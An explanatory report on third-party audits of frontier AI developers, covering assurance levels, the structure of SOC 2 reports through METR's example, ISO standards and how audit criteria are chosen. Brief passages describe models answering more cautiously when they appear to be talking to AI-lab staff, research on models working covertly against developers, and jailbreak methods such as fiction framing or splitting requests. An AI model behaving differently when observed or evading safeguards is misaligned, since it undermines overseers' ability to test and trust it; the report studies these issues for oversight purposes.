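# The scope and standards of third-party audits of frontier AI developers

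## What a third-party audit of an AI developer is

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an independent outsider compares the developer's claims or practices with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The model is the financial audit, in which an outside firm checks a company's books so that lenders and shareholders don't have to rely on the company's word. Auditing AI developers is a new practice, and demand for it has grown faster than the practice has developed. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies that signed the White House's AI accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Illinois's frontier AI law includes independent third-party audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*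 reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of this kind involves.

Frontier AI developers train general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability, though definitions of "frontier" vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for such audits, counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. California's law SB 53 instead defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the law's duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

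The two tests can give different results for the same company. A company that stops improving its models no longer meets the first definition after about a year, but a model that has crossed the computing threshold stays above it permanently. A laboratory that found a way to train with much less computing could match the best models without ever reaching California's threshold. Brundage and colleagues prefer to use capability because it bears more directly on risk. The advantage of a computing threshold is that a company can usually tell before training starts whether it will cross it.

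Most audits of frontier AI developers will have to deal with a safety framework, the developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model.

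### The parties, the claim and the criteria

Much of the vocabulary comes from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for checking anything other than past financial accounts. The responsible party is whoever answers for the thing under examination, in this case the developer. The practitioner is the auditor. The intended users are the people the auditor expects to read the report, such as a regulator, an insurer, or a hospital considering buying the model. Under the standard, work counts as assurance only if its purpose is to raise the confidence of someone other than the responsible party. The developer often hires the auditor, which is the source of most worries about auditors' independence.

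A developer might claim that its model refuses to help make biological weapons. An auditor can do very little with a claim this vague, because the company may run a dozen versions of the model, "help" could mean a full protocol or a hint, and "refuses" could mean always or nearly always. These points are settled by criteria, which the IAASB defines as the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate the subject. For example, the criteria could require the public version, with its safeguards on, to refuse at least 99% of 500 requests written by outside biologists, and require the company to repeat the test before every update.

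Under the standard, the auditor collects evidence about the claim and judges it by its quantity, called sufficiency, and its quality, called appropriateness. Five hundred requests, for example, may be enough in number but still be the wrong ones to examine. The auditor then compares the evidence with the criteria and writes a conclusion on whether the claim contains a material misstatement, meaning an error big enough to matter to the reader. Omissions count too, so a developer that reported its 99% figure but left out the week when its filter was down could have misstated its record as badly as one that invented the figure.

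The developer and the auditor can divide the work in two ways. In an attestation engagement, the developer usually measures itself first and the auditor reports on the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring.

### Other ways to check the same claim

Several other activities could take up the biological weapons claim, and people often call all of them audits.

An evaluation is a test or study of what a model does. Someone sends the 500 requests and counts the refusals. The count can become evidence in an audit, but it carries no judgement about whether the company met a standard. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, for any measurement or analysis of a model or of the organisation behind it, and they keep "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit in their sense contains both.)

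A red-team exercise is an evaluation in which testers try to get a model to comply with harmful requests, using methods a malicious user might try, such as disguising a request as fiction or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. One success disproves the claim that the model always refuses such requests. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have lacked skill or time. The Frontier Model Forum includes this kind of testing in its account of third-party assessment but expressly excludes wider AI auditing and checks on regulatory compliance.

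OpenAI's recent agreements with four outside evaluators come close to being third-party audits. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Apollo Research will study whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether existing safeguards would catch it. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Depending on the work, these groups can see model checkpoints, source code and training data, and can talk to the responsible engineers. Even with this much access, the work would not be an audit unless somebody also set criteria and reached a conclusion about whether they were met.

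In certification, a body checks an organisation against a fixed standard and issues a certificate. To certify the biological weapons claim, somebody would first have to write a standard for refusal, and in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still described a lack of technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. Developers do hold security paperwork. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, mention ISO certificates and SOC 2, although a SOC 2 engagement produces an auditor's report rather than a certificate. They found little evidence that outside assurance extended to company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

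Gomez and colleagues write about internal audit, a function inside the company that reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. It is designed to have unrestricted access to internal information, which is more than most outsiders get. On the biological weapons claim, internal auditors could test the refusals themselves, check whether someone getting around the safeguards would appear in the company's logs, and find out who has the power to override a blocked release. The board may find the results convincing, but an insurer or a regulator has good reason to doubt a company's audit of itself.

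A government inspector's powers come from law, so the inspector doesn't need the company's invitation. The inspector checks whether the company has broken that law, and the visit can lead to a penalty. Government bodies also evaluate AI models, which is different from inspection. Brundage and colleagues point to testing before release by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed.

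### How sure the auditor has to be

Auditors work to one of two levels of assurance defined in the IAASB standard. The level of assurance is how much confidence the report's conclusion is meant to give, and neither level amounts to certainty.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion directly. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively, saying whether anything turned up that suggests a material misstatement. The work must still be likely to raise the reader's confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount. Brundage and colleagues adapt the idea for AI in four grades, called AI Assurance Levels.

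Agreed-upon procedures are a different service that readers easily mistake for assurance. Under IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the practitioner and the client agree on a list of steps. The practitioner carries them out and reports the factual results, with no opinion attached, and readers draw their own conclusions. US practice has the same three services, which Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* lists as examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures. With invented figures, the three reports on the biological weapons claim might end like this:

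| Service | US name | Last lines of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Examination | "In our opinion, the developer's statement that its model met the refusal criteria from January to June is free from material misstatement." |
| Limited assurance | Review | "Based on the work we did, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially misstated." |
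| Agreed-upon procedures | Agreed-upon procedures | "We sent the 500 listed requests to the model on March 3. It refused 497 of them." |

The last of these commits the practitioner to the least, although it looks the most solid because it contains a number that anyone could check. The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter for auditors, explains that such work cannot support a conclusion because the practitioner has not assessed which errors would matter or how likely they are, and so cannot tell whether the evidence is enough. The three answers that got through may have been trivial, or one may have been a usable recipe. PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, a standard from the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, rules out both an opinion and a negatively worded conclusion, and restricts the report to the parties who agreed on the steps.

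This modest format has some merit for AI because, where nobody has settled what refusal rate is good enough, reporting a bare count is more honest than giving an opinion. The danger is that the developer helps to choose the procedures. The IAASB's rules offer some protection by requiring a practitioner to turn down the job if the facts show that the procedures do not suit its purpose. But a reader who sees "497 of 500" over an auditor's signature will probably infer an opinion that the auditor did not give.

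### Following a policy and being safe

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that, before each release, biologists will test the model for dangerous knowledge and a safety committee will read their results before approving the launch. An outside evaluator sends the new public model 500 requests, and it refuses them all. But the biologists ran out of time, the committee never met, and forty engineers are using an internal copy of the model without the refusal training. The evaluator's result is correct, but it doesn't show whether the company kept its promises, and it doesn't cover the riskier internal copy.

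Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which the auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. The internal copy is one source of this error. Another is changing filters or tools after the test, which can alter what the system does even if the underlying model stays the same. Theft is a third, since a thief who takes the model's weights (the numbers set in training) can run the model without any of the safeguards that the evaluator saw working.

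Suppose the same company keeps both promises. The biologists run their test, the committee meets and keeps minutes, and strict access controls protect the internal copy. But the test consists of textbook questions about pathogens, and nobody has checked whether the model could coach a beginner through the practical work. The Frontier Model Forum raises this concern about biological weapons tests, some of which may measure little beyond general microbiology. An auditor who assessed only compliance would accurately report that the company had followed its framework, even though the model could still be dangerous.

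The law alone does not close this gap. AGORA's text of SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework and prohibits materially false statements about doing so, but the developer defines the thresholds. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that another California statute, from September 2026, defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. An audit could meet that definition without concluding whether the controls are good enough.

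Better model tests would help, but models may answer a tester differently from other users. Krywko describes work, published by Transluce in August 2026, that kept the tasks the same and varied only who the model appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory. Some older models mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones no longer do. So 500 refusals given to an obvious tester are somewhat weaker evidence of how a model would respond to a stranger.

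An auditor of an AI developer needs records of what the company did and tests of whether it was enough. No auditor can examine every model, team and decision. The practical questions are what every audit must cover, what a developer or a law may add to that, and what counts as proof.

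## How a SOC 2 report is built

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects the systems and data that its customers depend on. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. This mix of required and optional topics makes the format a natural starting point for a wider audit. Some AI developers already have SOC 2 reports on their ordinary information security.

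The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, writes both sets of rules used to produce a SOC 2 report. Its attestation standards cover how an accountant plans the work, gathers evidence and words the conclusion. Its Trust Services Criteria are the benchmarks the accountant uses to judge the company. The chair of an AICPA task force led the development of SOC 2 and revisions of the criteria, according to a speaker's biography from the University of Waterloo (2025).

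The format grew out of business customers' worries about their suppliers. A hospital that rents billing software can't easily inspect the supplier's servers, and a supplier with two thousand customers can't host two thousand inspections, so one accountant inspects the supplier and the customers read the report. On Silver and Lazzarotti's podcast *We Get Privacy*, the auditor Eric Ratcliffe traces the practice back almost 30 years to the AICPA standard SAS 70, which the AICPA reworked and renamed about 15 years ago. His own firm hires a competitor to report on it every year.

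METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, has published its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* online. Insight Assurance signed the report in December 2025. It is a useful example because companies often share these reports only with customers and prospective customers. METR doesn't build frontier models, but it holds secrets for the companies that do.

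### Security and the four optional categories

The AICPA sorts the security criteria into nine series, numbered CC1 to CC9. "CC" stands for common criteria, and Sikich, an accounting firm, explains that these are the complete set for security. They are common because they also apply to the other categories, some of which need a few extra criteria on top. METR's report lists 33 common criteria, with METR's own controls under nearly all of them:

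| Series | Subject | Number of criteria | One of METR's controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Control environment | 5 | Background checks on new employees |
| CC2 | Communication and information | 3 | Written security commitments to customers |
| CC3 | Risk assessment | 4 | A yearly risk assessment that considers fraud |
| CC4 | Monitoring | 2 | A yearly self-assessment of the controls |
| CC5 | Control activities | 3 | A yearly review of security policies |
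| CC6 | Logical and physical access | 8 | A quarterly review of who has access |
| CC7 | System operations | 5 | A yearly test of the incident response plan |
| CC8 | Change management | 1 | Testing and approval before a change goes live |
| CC9 | Risk mitigation | 2 | Cybersecurity insurance |

The 17 criteria in CC1 to CC5 come from an internal control framework by COSO, a group of US accounting and finance associations, and most of them have little to do with computers. CC1.2, for example, requires the board of directors to be independent of management and to oversee its controls. METR's controls for this criterion include having independent directors and briefing the board at least once a year on cybersecurity and privacy risk. An auditor could apply nearly the same criterion to an AI developer's biological weapons tests. CC6 to CC9 are closer to what most people mean by security, and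 include passwords, firewalls, intrusion alarms and software updates.

The four optional categories bring the total to 61 criteria, according to CLA's *New SOC 2 Report Framework Addresses Emerging Risks*. Availability adds three criteria on whether the system has enough capacity and can recover from a failure. Confidentiality adds two and privacy adds eighteen. In Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023), privacy covers personal data, while confidentiality covers sensitive information more generally. For an AI company, a user's name and chat history would raise privacy questions, and a corporate customer's unreleased product plans would raise confidentiality questions.

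Processing integrity adds the last five criteria. Baker Tilly says it requires systems to process data accurately, completely, on time and with proper authorisation. This fits payroll software better than it fits AI models, because each employee's pay has a correct amount that an auditor can recalculate. A chatbot that invents a court case may have handled the request completely, promptly and for an authorised user, and its developer may never have specified what a correct answer would be.

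The company chooses which optional categories to include. METR's auditor lists the selection of criteria among METR's responsibilities, and METR chose security alone.

### Criteria, points of focus and controls

A criterion states a result the company must achieve. CC8.1, for example, requires a company to design, test, approve and implement changes to its systems to meet its objectives. It sets no deadline or minimum number of reviewers.

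Under each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus, which are features that a good set of controls often has. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes some from the 2022 revision. One is that nobody should approve or test their own changes. Another is that companies should identify, test and approve software patches promptly, then check that they worked.

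A control describes what the company does, and the company writes it. At METR, someone other than the person who made a change has to approve it. Staff apply critical security patches within three days of identifying them and other security patches within seven. The AICPA does not set these deadlines, so another company could allow thirty days and still meet CC8.1 if its auditor agreed that this suited the company's risks and promises.

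Accounting firms describe points of focus differently. Wolf & Company says that the 2022 revisions introduced new control requirements. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says that a company's controls don't have to address every point, and that the company and its auditor should decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria. Baker Tilly's account is safer to rely on because it summarises the AICPA's own guide. CLA counts almost 300 points of focus across the five categories, so treating them all as compulsory would be a lot of work for a small company.

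The same control can appear under several criteria. METR lists its continuous vulnerability scans under eight of the 33, so if the scanner stopped working, METR would have a weaker case that it meets those eight.

Auditors judge changes under CC8.1 against the company's "objectives", and they apply many of the other criteria the same way. These objectives come largely from the company's promises to its customers and its requirements for its own system. METR's promises include encryption, intrusion detection and restricted access. Safety frameworks are similar, because the developer also chooses the promises it will later have to keep. SOC 2 partly limits this choice, because the common criteria require some access control, monitoring and incident response even from a company that promised its customers very little.

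### What the company writes

The company writes much of a SOC 2 report itself. The report starts with a description of the system, which the company prepares under AICPA rules called the description criteria. These are separate from the Trust Services Criteria. According to EY, management uses the description criteria to prepare the report, and both management and the auditor use the Trust Services Criteria to evaluate the controls.

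METR's description of its system is 13 pages long and covers infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures. The system is the platform METR uses to test AI models, including the servers that run the tests, the databases that hold the results, and a proxy service that passes requests to the models. Developers' sandboxes and accounts outside the production system are out of scope. The description also sorts METR's data by sensitivity. The category for outside collaborators' data includes information about the performance, identity or existence of a company's unreleased models.

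Management then makes an assertion. In METR's one-page assertion, management confirms "to the best of our knowledge and belief" that the description is fair and that the controls are suitably designed. The auditor gives an opinion on the same two points. The assertion puts management on record, so if the company has hidden a second, badly protected system, its managers have made a false statement and can't put all the blame on the auditor.

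### Subcontractors and customers

METR rents its servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which is a "subservice organisation" in SOC 2 terms. A company can include a subservice organisation in its report, in which case the auditor also examines that organisation's controls, or it can carve the organisation out. METR carved out AWS, so the report lists the kinds of control that AWS needs to have, but the auditor did not check whether AWS has them.

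Two of METR's criteria depend on AWS. For CC6.4, which covers physical access to buildings and equipment, METR lists no controls of its own and relies on AWS. For CC6.5, which covers disposal of old equipment, METR wipes data and disposes of its own devices, while AWS destroys the hardware behind the production system. METR reviews AWS's SOC 2 report every year, and a careful reader of METR's report would want to read it too.

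A carve-out is reasonable for a nonprofit of about 30 people that rents a small part of a large cloud service. It would matter much more for an AI developer that trains its models in another company's data centre, because the developer could obtain a clean report that does not cover the building where the model weights are stored.

A company can also leave some controls to its customers. For example, a company that sells access to an AI model might assume that each customer keeps its access keys secret and closes the accounts of people who leave. SOC 2 calls these complementary user entity controls, and the company has to list any it relies on. A customer that doesn't read the list may think the company is handling them. METR states in its description that it relies on none, which is plausible because it operates the platform only internally.

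### One date or a whole period

METR's report is a Type 1, which covers the design of controls on one date, in this case August 1, 2025. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. Insight Assurance, METR's auditor, produced a Type 2 report for Regula, which sells identity verification products. According to Biometric Update's *Regula completes SOC 2 Type II audit for identity verification products*, the examination covered only security, for three products over 12 months.

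METR, for example, says that it removes departing employees' access within three days. For a Type 1 report, the auditor can establish that this rule exists, that someone is responsible for it, and that three days is sensible. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would also sample from a list of people who left during the year and compare the date each person left with the date their account was closed.

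Suppose a different company has the same rule, and its auditor checks 25 departures. The company closed the accounts on time in 23 cases and left them open for three weeks in the other two. Each late closure is an exception, meaning an instance in which a tested control did not operate as described. A Type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and results, so the reader would see both exceptions, perhaps with an explanation from management.

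An auditor who finds an exception can still give an unqualified opinion, meaning one without reservations, if the company met the criterion in spite of it. Another control may have caught the problem, such as a review of all accounts that found the two open ones before anyone used them. If nobody noticed and a former employee logged in, the auditor might give a qualified opinion, meaning that the company met the criteria except in a stated respect. The auditor gives an adverse opinion when failures affect the whole system, and may decline to give an opinion if they can't get enough evidence.

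A reader who only checks whether the opinion is clean, or "unqualified", can miss important problems. One unqualified report may contain no exceptions while another contains fifteen, and those fifteen may be concentrated in the one area that matters to a particular customer. In a report on an AI developer, a few late laptop updates could take up as much space as a few unexplained downloads of model weights, which would be more serious.

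### What METR's report supports

Insight Assurance gave METR an unqualified opinion with reasonable assurance. It concluded that METR's description fairly presents the platform as of August 1, 2025. It also concluded that the design of METR's controls was suitable for keeping its security promises, provided that the controls worked and AWS handled its share of security.

An outside accountant compared METR's controls with 33 published criteria and found no material gap in their design. For an AI company deciding whether to give METR an unreleased model, that is better evidence than a questionnaire METR filled in itself. But the opinion doesn't cover whether METR followed its own rules, so the company would want to ask for a Type 2 report, or at least for some recent patching and access records.

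The AI company would probably also care about confidentiality, which METR did not select. METR says in its description that it has protected collaborators' data with code names, separation between teams, short retention periods and client-side encryption. The list of controls under the criteria does not specifically include any of these methods, though it does include more general controls on confidential data, such as encrypted storage and disposal procedures.

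METR's security promises also include penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into the system. The list of controls includes vulnerability scans but no penetration test. The auditor may have reasonably decided that the scans and other controls met the criteria. Still, a customer that cares about these tests should ask METR for the latest results, because the clean opinion doesn't show that any took place.

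Parts of the list read like standard text for a company that sells software. One control has METR deleting customers' data when they "leave the service", although METR runs the platform only for itself. The introduction to the list also refers to work done "throughout the period August 1, 2025", which uses Type 2 wording for a single day. Neither problem changes the auditor's opinion, but both suggest that a reader should ask how closely a company's listed controls match its actual work, especially if the same format is going to cover something as unusual as training a frontier model.

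The report was also partly out of date by the time the auditor signed it on December 16, more than four months after the date it covers. METR notes that it had by then changed the main internal service it uses and develops. An AI developer can release a new model in four months.

The auditor examined whether the platform keeps intruders out and formed no view on whether METR's tests measure dangerous capabilities well, so the report does not support the results of METR's evaluations of AI models. Processing integrity would have been a little more relevant to those results, because it could cover whether the platform records and scores test runs completely and accurately, but a test can be scored accurately and still be a poor test of the danger.

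The auditor restricts use of the report to readers who understand controls and their limits, including METR's management, the platform's users and prospective users, business partners, and regulators. Anyone can download it, but it is not intended for the general public.

### SOC 2+ and outside criteria

A company can ask its auditor to also cover criteria set by organizations other than the AICPA in the same report, which accountants call SOC 2+. A company that handles medical records might add the requirements of HITRUST, a framework common in US health care. A cloud provider might add the Cloud Security Alliance's list of cloud controls.

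In a SOC 2+ report, the company first maps its controls to both the SOC 2 criteria and the added criteria. Many will overlap, so a single test of how the company removes departing staff's access, for example, can count toward both. The auditor then tests the remaining controls and gives a conclusion on the added criteria as well. Those criteria must be available to readers and clear enough that different auditors would reach similar conclusions. Moss Adams also tells companies to write system descriptions that meet the updated disclosure guidance for SOC 2+.

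An AI developer could in principle use SOC 2+ to add safety criteria without waiting for the AICPA to write any. The AICPA has joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company on a combined offering, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as SOC 2 plus AIUC-1 for AI agents. But customers can't tell from the plus sign what a company added. They would have to read the criteria to learn whether they include demanding tests for dangerous capabilities or just a short list of policies.

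### ISO certificates

Outside the United States, companies often show their security with a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The main clauses, one of the standard's two parts, require every certified organisation to set a scope, give leaders responsibility, assess risks, run internal audits, and correct what goes wrong.

The other part is an annex, which has 93 controls in the 2022 edition. The organisation works out which controls its risks call for, compares them with the annex to make sure it hasn't overlooked any, and records the result in a Statement of Applicability. The statement gives a reason for including or leaving out each control in the annex. A company with no offices might leave out a control on securing offices, but it could not leave out the risk assessment, which is in the compulsory clauses.

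ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same structure to AI. It requires an organisation that develops or uses AI to set up a management system for it, including an assessment of how its AI systems could affect people and society. It also has an annex of controls, from which the organisation chooses and explains its choices. A third standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors.

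| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over a described system | Management of information security | Management of AI |
| Required | The security criteria | The main clauses | The main clauses |
| Open to choice | Four more categories, and the company's own controls | Controls, with reasons for leaving out any in the annex | Controls, with reasons for leaving out any in the annex |
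| Who checks | An independent accountant | A certification body | A certification body, under ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Result | A detailed report with an opinion | A certificate | A certificate |

SOC 2 did not require METR to explain why it chose only security, whereas a company seeking an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has to justify in writing every control in the annex that it leaves out. That requirement is worth adopting in audits of AI developers. A developer that wanted to skip a module on biological weapons, for example, would have to give a reason, and an auditor could challenge it.

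A certificate gives readers much less information than a SOC 2 report. It names the organisation, the standard and the scope, but generally leaves out individual tests and their results. The scope can also be narrow. Biometric Update reports that Regula's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers specified software management and engineering activities. A hurried buyer could easily assume it covers the whole company.

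Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be. A developer could assess the impact of its model carefully, record that the remaining risk was acceptable, review the decision every year, and keep its certificate. Another developer could use the same process and decide not to release a similar model.

### The 2026 drafts

The Trust Services Criteria date from 2017. The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but did not change the criteria. In October 2026 it published an exposure draft (a proposed text for public comment) that would change the criteria too.

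*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would reorganise the criteria, combine those that overlap, remove some that are no longer needed, add requirements in areas that need more attention, and make the wording more consistent. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice-president, said the revisions should make the reports more usable and help the criteria adapt to changing technology. The AICPA is accepting comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies can adopt them earlier.

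According to Umesh, the draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, training data management, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, and risks from automated decisions. It also covers prompt manipulation (writing input that tricks a model into misbehaving) and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from).

Auditors can already cover some of this. Baker Tilly fits AI into the current criteria through access controls on model code and datasets, records of model behavior, and tracking of every change to a model. The new points would make auditors less likely to overlook these subjects and give auditors and companies a shared starting list.

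But the AI additions that Umesh describes are points of focus, and under the AICPA's current guidance a company's controls don't have to address every one. If that guidance stays the same, a company could leave out the point on data poisoning and still receive a clean opinion, provided its controls met the criterion that the point falls under. A separate criterion on data poisoning would be harder to avoid. Anyone who wants SOC 2 to be stricter about AI could raise this in the consultation.

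The subjects on Umesh's list also suit a company that uses AI in its service better than one that builds frontier models. A bank with a customer service chatbot should guard against prompt manipulation and tell customers that a machine wrote the answer. A frontier developer should do the same, but it also has to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or could work against the developer's own staff. Nothing on the list specifically concerns these dangerous capabilities, though "model monitoring" might catch some signs of them, depending on what the company decided to monitor.

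A second draft followed in November. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reports that the AICPA is also seeking comments on the rules for describing the system. These rules could matter for AI developers, because a description that left out models used internally would make the report seriously incomplete. The attestation standards are changing more slowly. AICPA (2026) announced proposed updates in February, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that they would take effect for engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029.

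The deadline for the six companies in the White House's AI accord to hire auditors is two weeks before comments on the October draft close. If those auditors start with SOC 2, they will probably have to use the 2017 criteria and write their own for anything specific to frontier AI.

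## Choosing what the developer is judged against

An auditor needs something to compare the developer's work with. SOC 2 supplies 33 criteria for security, but none for deciding whether a company has dealt properly with a model that might help someone build a weapon. The auditor has to judge that against the developer's own safety framework, a law or an industry standard. The choice matters because a company with the same records can pass against one set of criteria and fail against another.

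### Four tests for a criterion

Under the AICPA's attestation standards, an accountant can accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable. They must be relevant to the subject of the report and objective, meaning free from bias. They must be measurable, so that different people examining the same facts would reach reasonably consistent results, in numbers or in words. They must also be complete, leaving out nothing likely to change a reader's decision. The international standard, ISAE 3000, has slightly different requirements with much the same effect.

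Suppose a developer's safety framework contains these two commitments:

1. "Before we give a new model to anyone outside the company, our biosecurity team will run our published 200-question laboratory test on a copy without refusal training. If the copy scores above 60%, we will not release the model until the head of safety has approved extra safeguards in writing."
2. "We will take appropriate steps to make sure that our most powerful models are safe before we release them widely."

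An auditor can check the first commitment by listing every model the company released during the year, comparing the date of each test with the date of each release, rescoring the answers, and looking for the signature. Two auditors would almost always agree on the result. With the second commitment, they would have to argue about what "appropriate", "most powerful", "safe" and "widely" mean. One might accept an afternoon of testing where the other would want six months.

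The first commitment does less well on the other tests. Its relevance depends on whether a model's answers to laboratory questions indicate anything about its ability to coach a real person. Its objectivity depends on how the company chose 60%. If the company picked that number after seeing its new model score 55%, it biased the criterion in its own favour. The commitment is also incomplete as a standard for safety because it doesn't cover hacking or employees' use of the model before release.

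An auditor could still use the first commitment as a criterion if the report describes its subject narrowly. The commitment can support a conclusion that the company followed its procedure for biological testing before release, but not that the model is safe. The second commitment needs rewriting before an auditor can use it, and the company's staff might find while rewriting it that they had never agreed on what it meant.

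Audits therefore favour promises that are easy to check, which gives a developer some reason to replace broad promises with narrow ones. Audits also do little to stop a developer from setting itself a standard that is too lax. If the company changed 60% to 95%, the commitment would be just as measurable and much easier to keep.

### Promises that the developer sets itself

The obvious criteria are those in the developer's own safety framework, which it has already published and its staff should know. But a lax framework is easy to comply with. Suppose one developer promises to add safeguards once a model can give a biology student useful help with a pathogen, and another promises to add them once a model can design and produce a weapon with no human involvement. The second developer may never have to add safeguards, and its auditor could find full compliance every year. The first developer's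 auditor might find several breaches of a much stricter policy. A reader who compared the two reports would trust the second developer more, even though its policy requires less.

Penalties can make this worse. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets a court fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of revenue and probably wouldn't worry them much, but their lawyers may still advise them not to write down anything they might fail to do.

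Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds a related gap in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. OpenAI proposed that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Khan points out that this audit would test whether a developer complied with its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or whether it had good reasons for its redactions.

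The case for letting developers set their own criteria is that nobody yet knows which criteria are right. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise, and describes how hard it is to build evaluations that measure what their designers intend. Khan writes that loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development) have no accepted measurements. If a legislature wrote a particular test into law, every developer might have to keep running it long after it stopped being informative. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing could stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. Letting developers try different thresholds also allows others to compare them.

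This argument is much stronger for some parts of a framework than for others. The right threshold for loss of control is an open scientific question. But a developer should clearly finish its tests before release, and someone other than a safeguard's builder should check that it works. SOC 2 auditors have dealt with similar requirements for years. A law could require both now and leave the thresholds to developers for a while longer.

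### Minimum standards set by the government

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the federal government set minimum standards. These would apply to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Illinois and California use revenue instead of spending, so a new laboratory with billions from investors and hardly any customers would be exempt from their strictest duties but covered by ARI's plan.

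Each developer would still write its own framework, but it would have to cover five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive hacking
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

In each area, the developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, and what result would make it act. A regulator would then set minimum standards for all the frameworks and revise them on a fixed schedule.

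ARI separates compliance assurance, which checks whether the developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework meets the federal minimum. In the example of the two developers, the second would pass the compliance check but fail the adequacy check if a sensible minimum were in force. ARI would eventually let accredited private organisations share the compliance work, but would never let them judge adequacy, because it considers that a public policy decision.

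The plan would also let the regulator relax a technical requirement if safety research justified it, but never accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. That limit would stop developers from loosening their commitments when a competitor gets ahead. But a regulator can enforce a margin of safety only if it can measure one, and it can't yet do that for loss of control. It could easily end up preserving the old tests because changing them would look like lowering the standard.

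Another advantage of fixed minimums is that the developer knows them in advance. ARI claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If so, the government is making adequacy decisions against a standard that no auditor could use, because nobody outside the government can read it.

### Industry standards

Industry standards fall between the other two sources. Developers, auditors and researchers write them together, so no single company can set the standard it is judged against. They can also change faster than a statute. The security criteria in SOC 2 are one example.

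Frontier AI has nothing as specific yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls it the only generally recognised framework, which seems too strong given ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST framework is voluntary and, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

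The companies with the most expertise are also the ones that would have to meet the standard. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly favours the White House accord's flexible approach, warns that smaller companies would have no say in rules that may later govern them. Large companies might also agree on a standard that matches what they already do, since every member could then pass at no extra cost.
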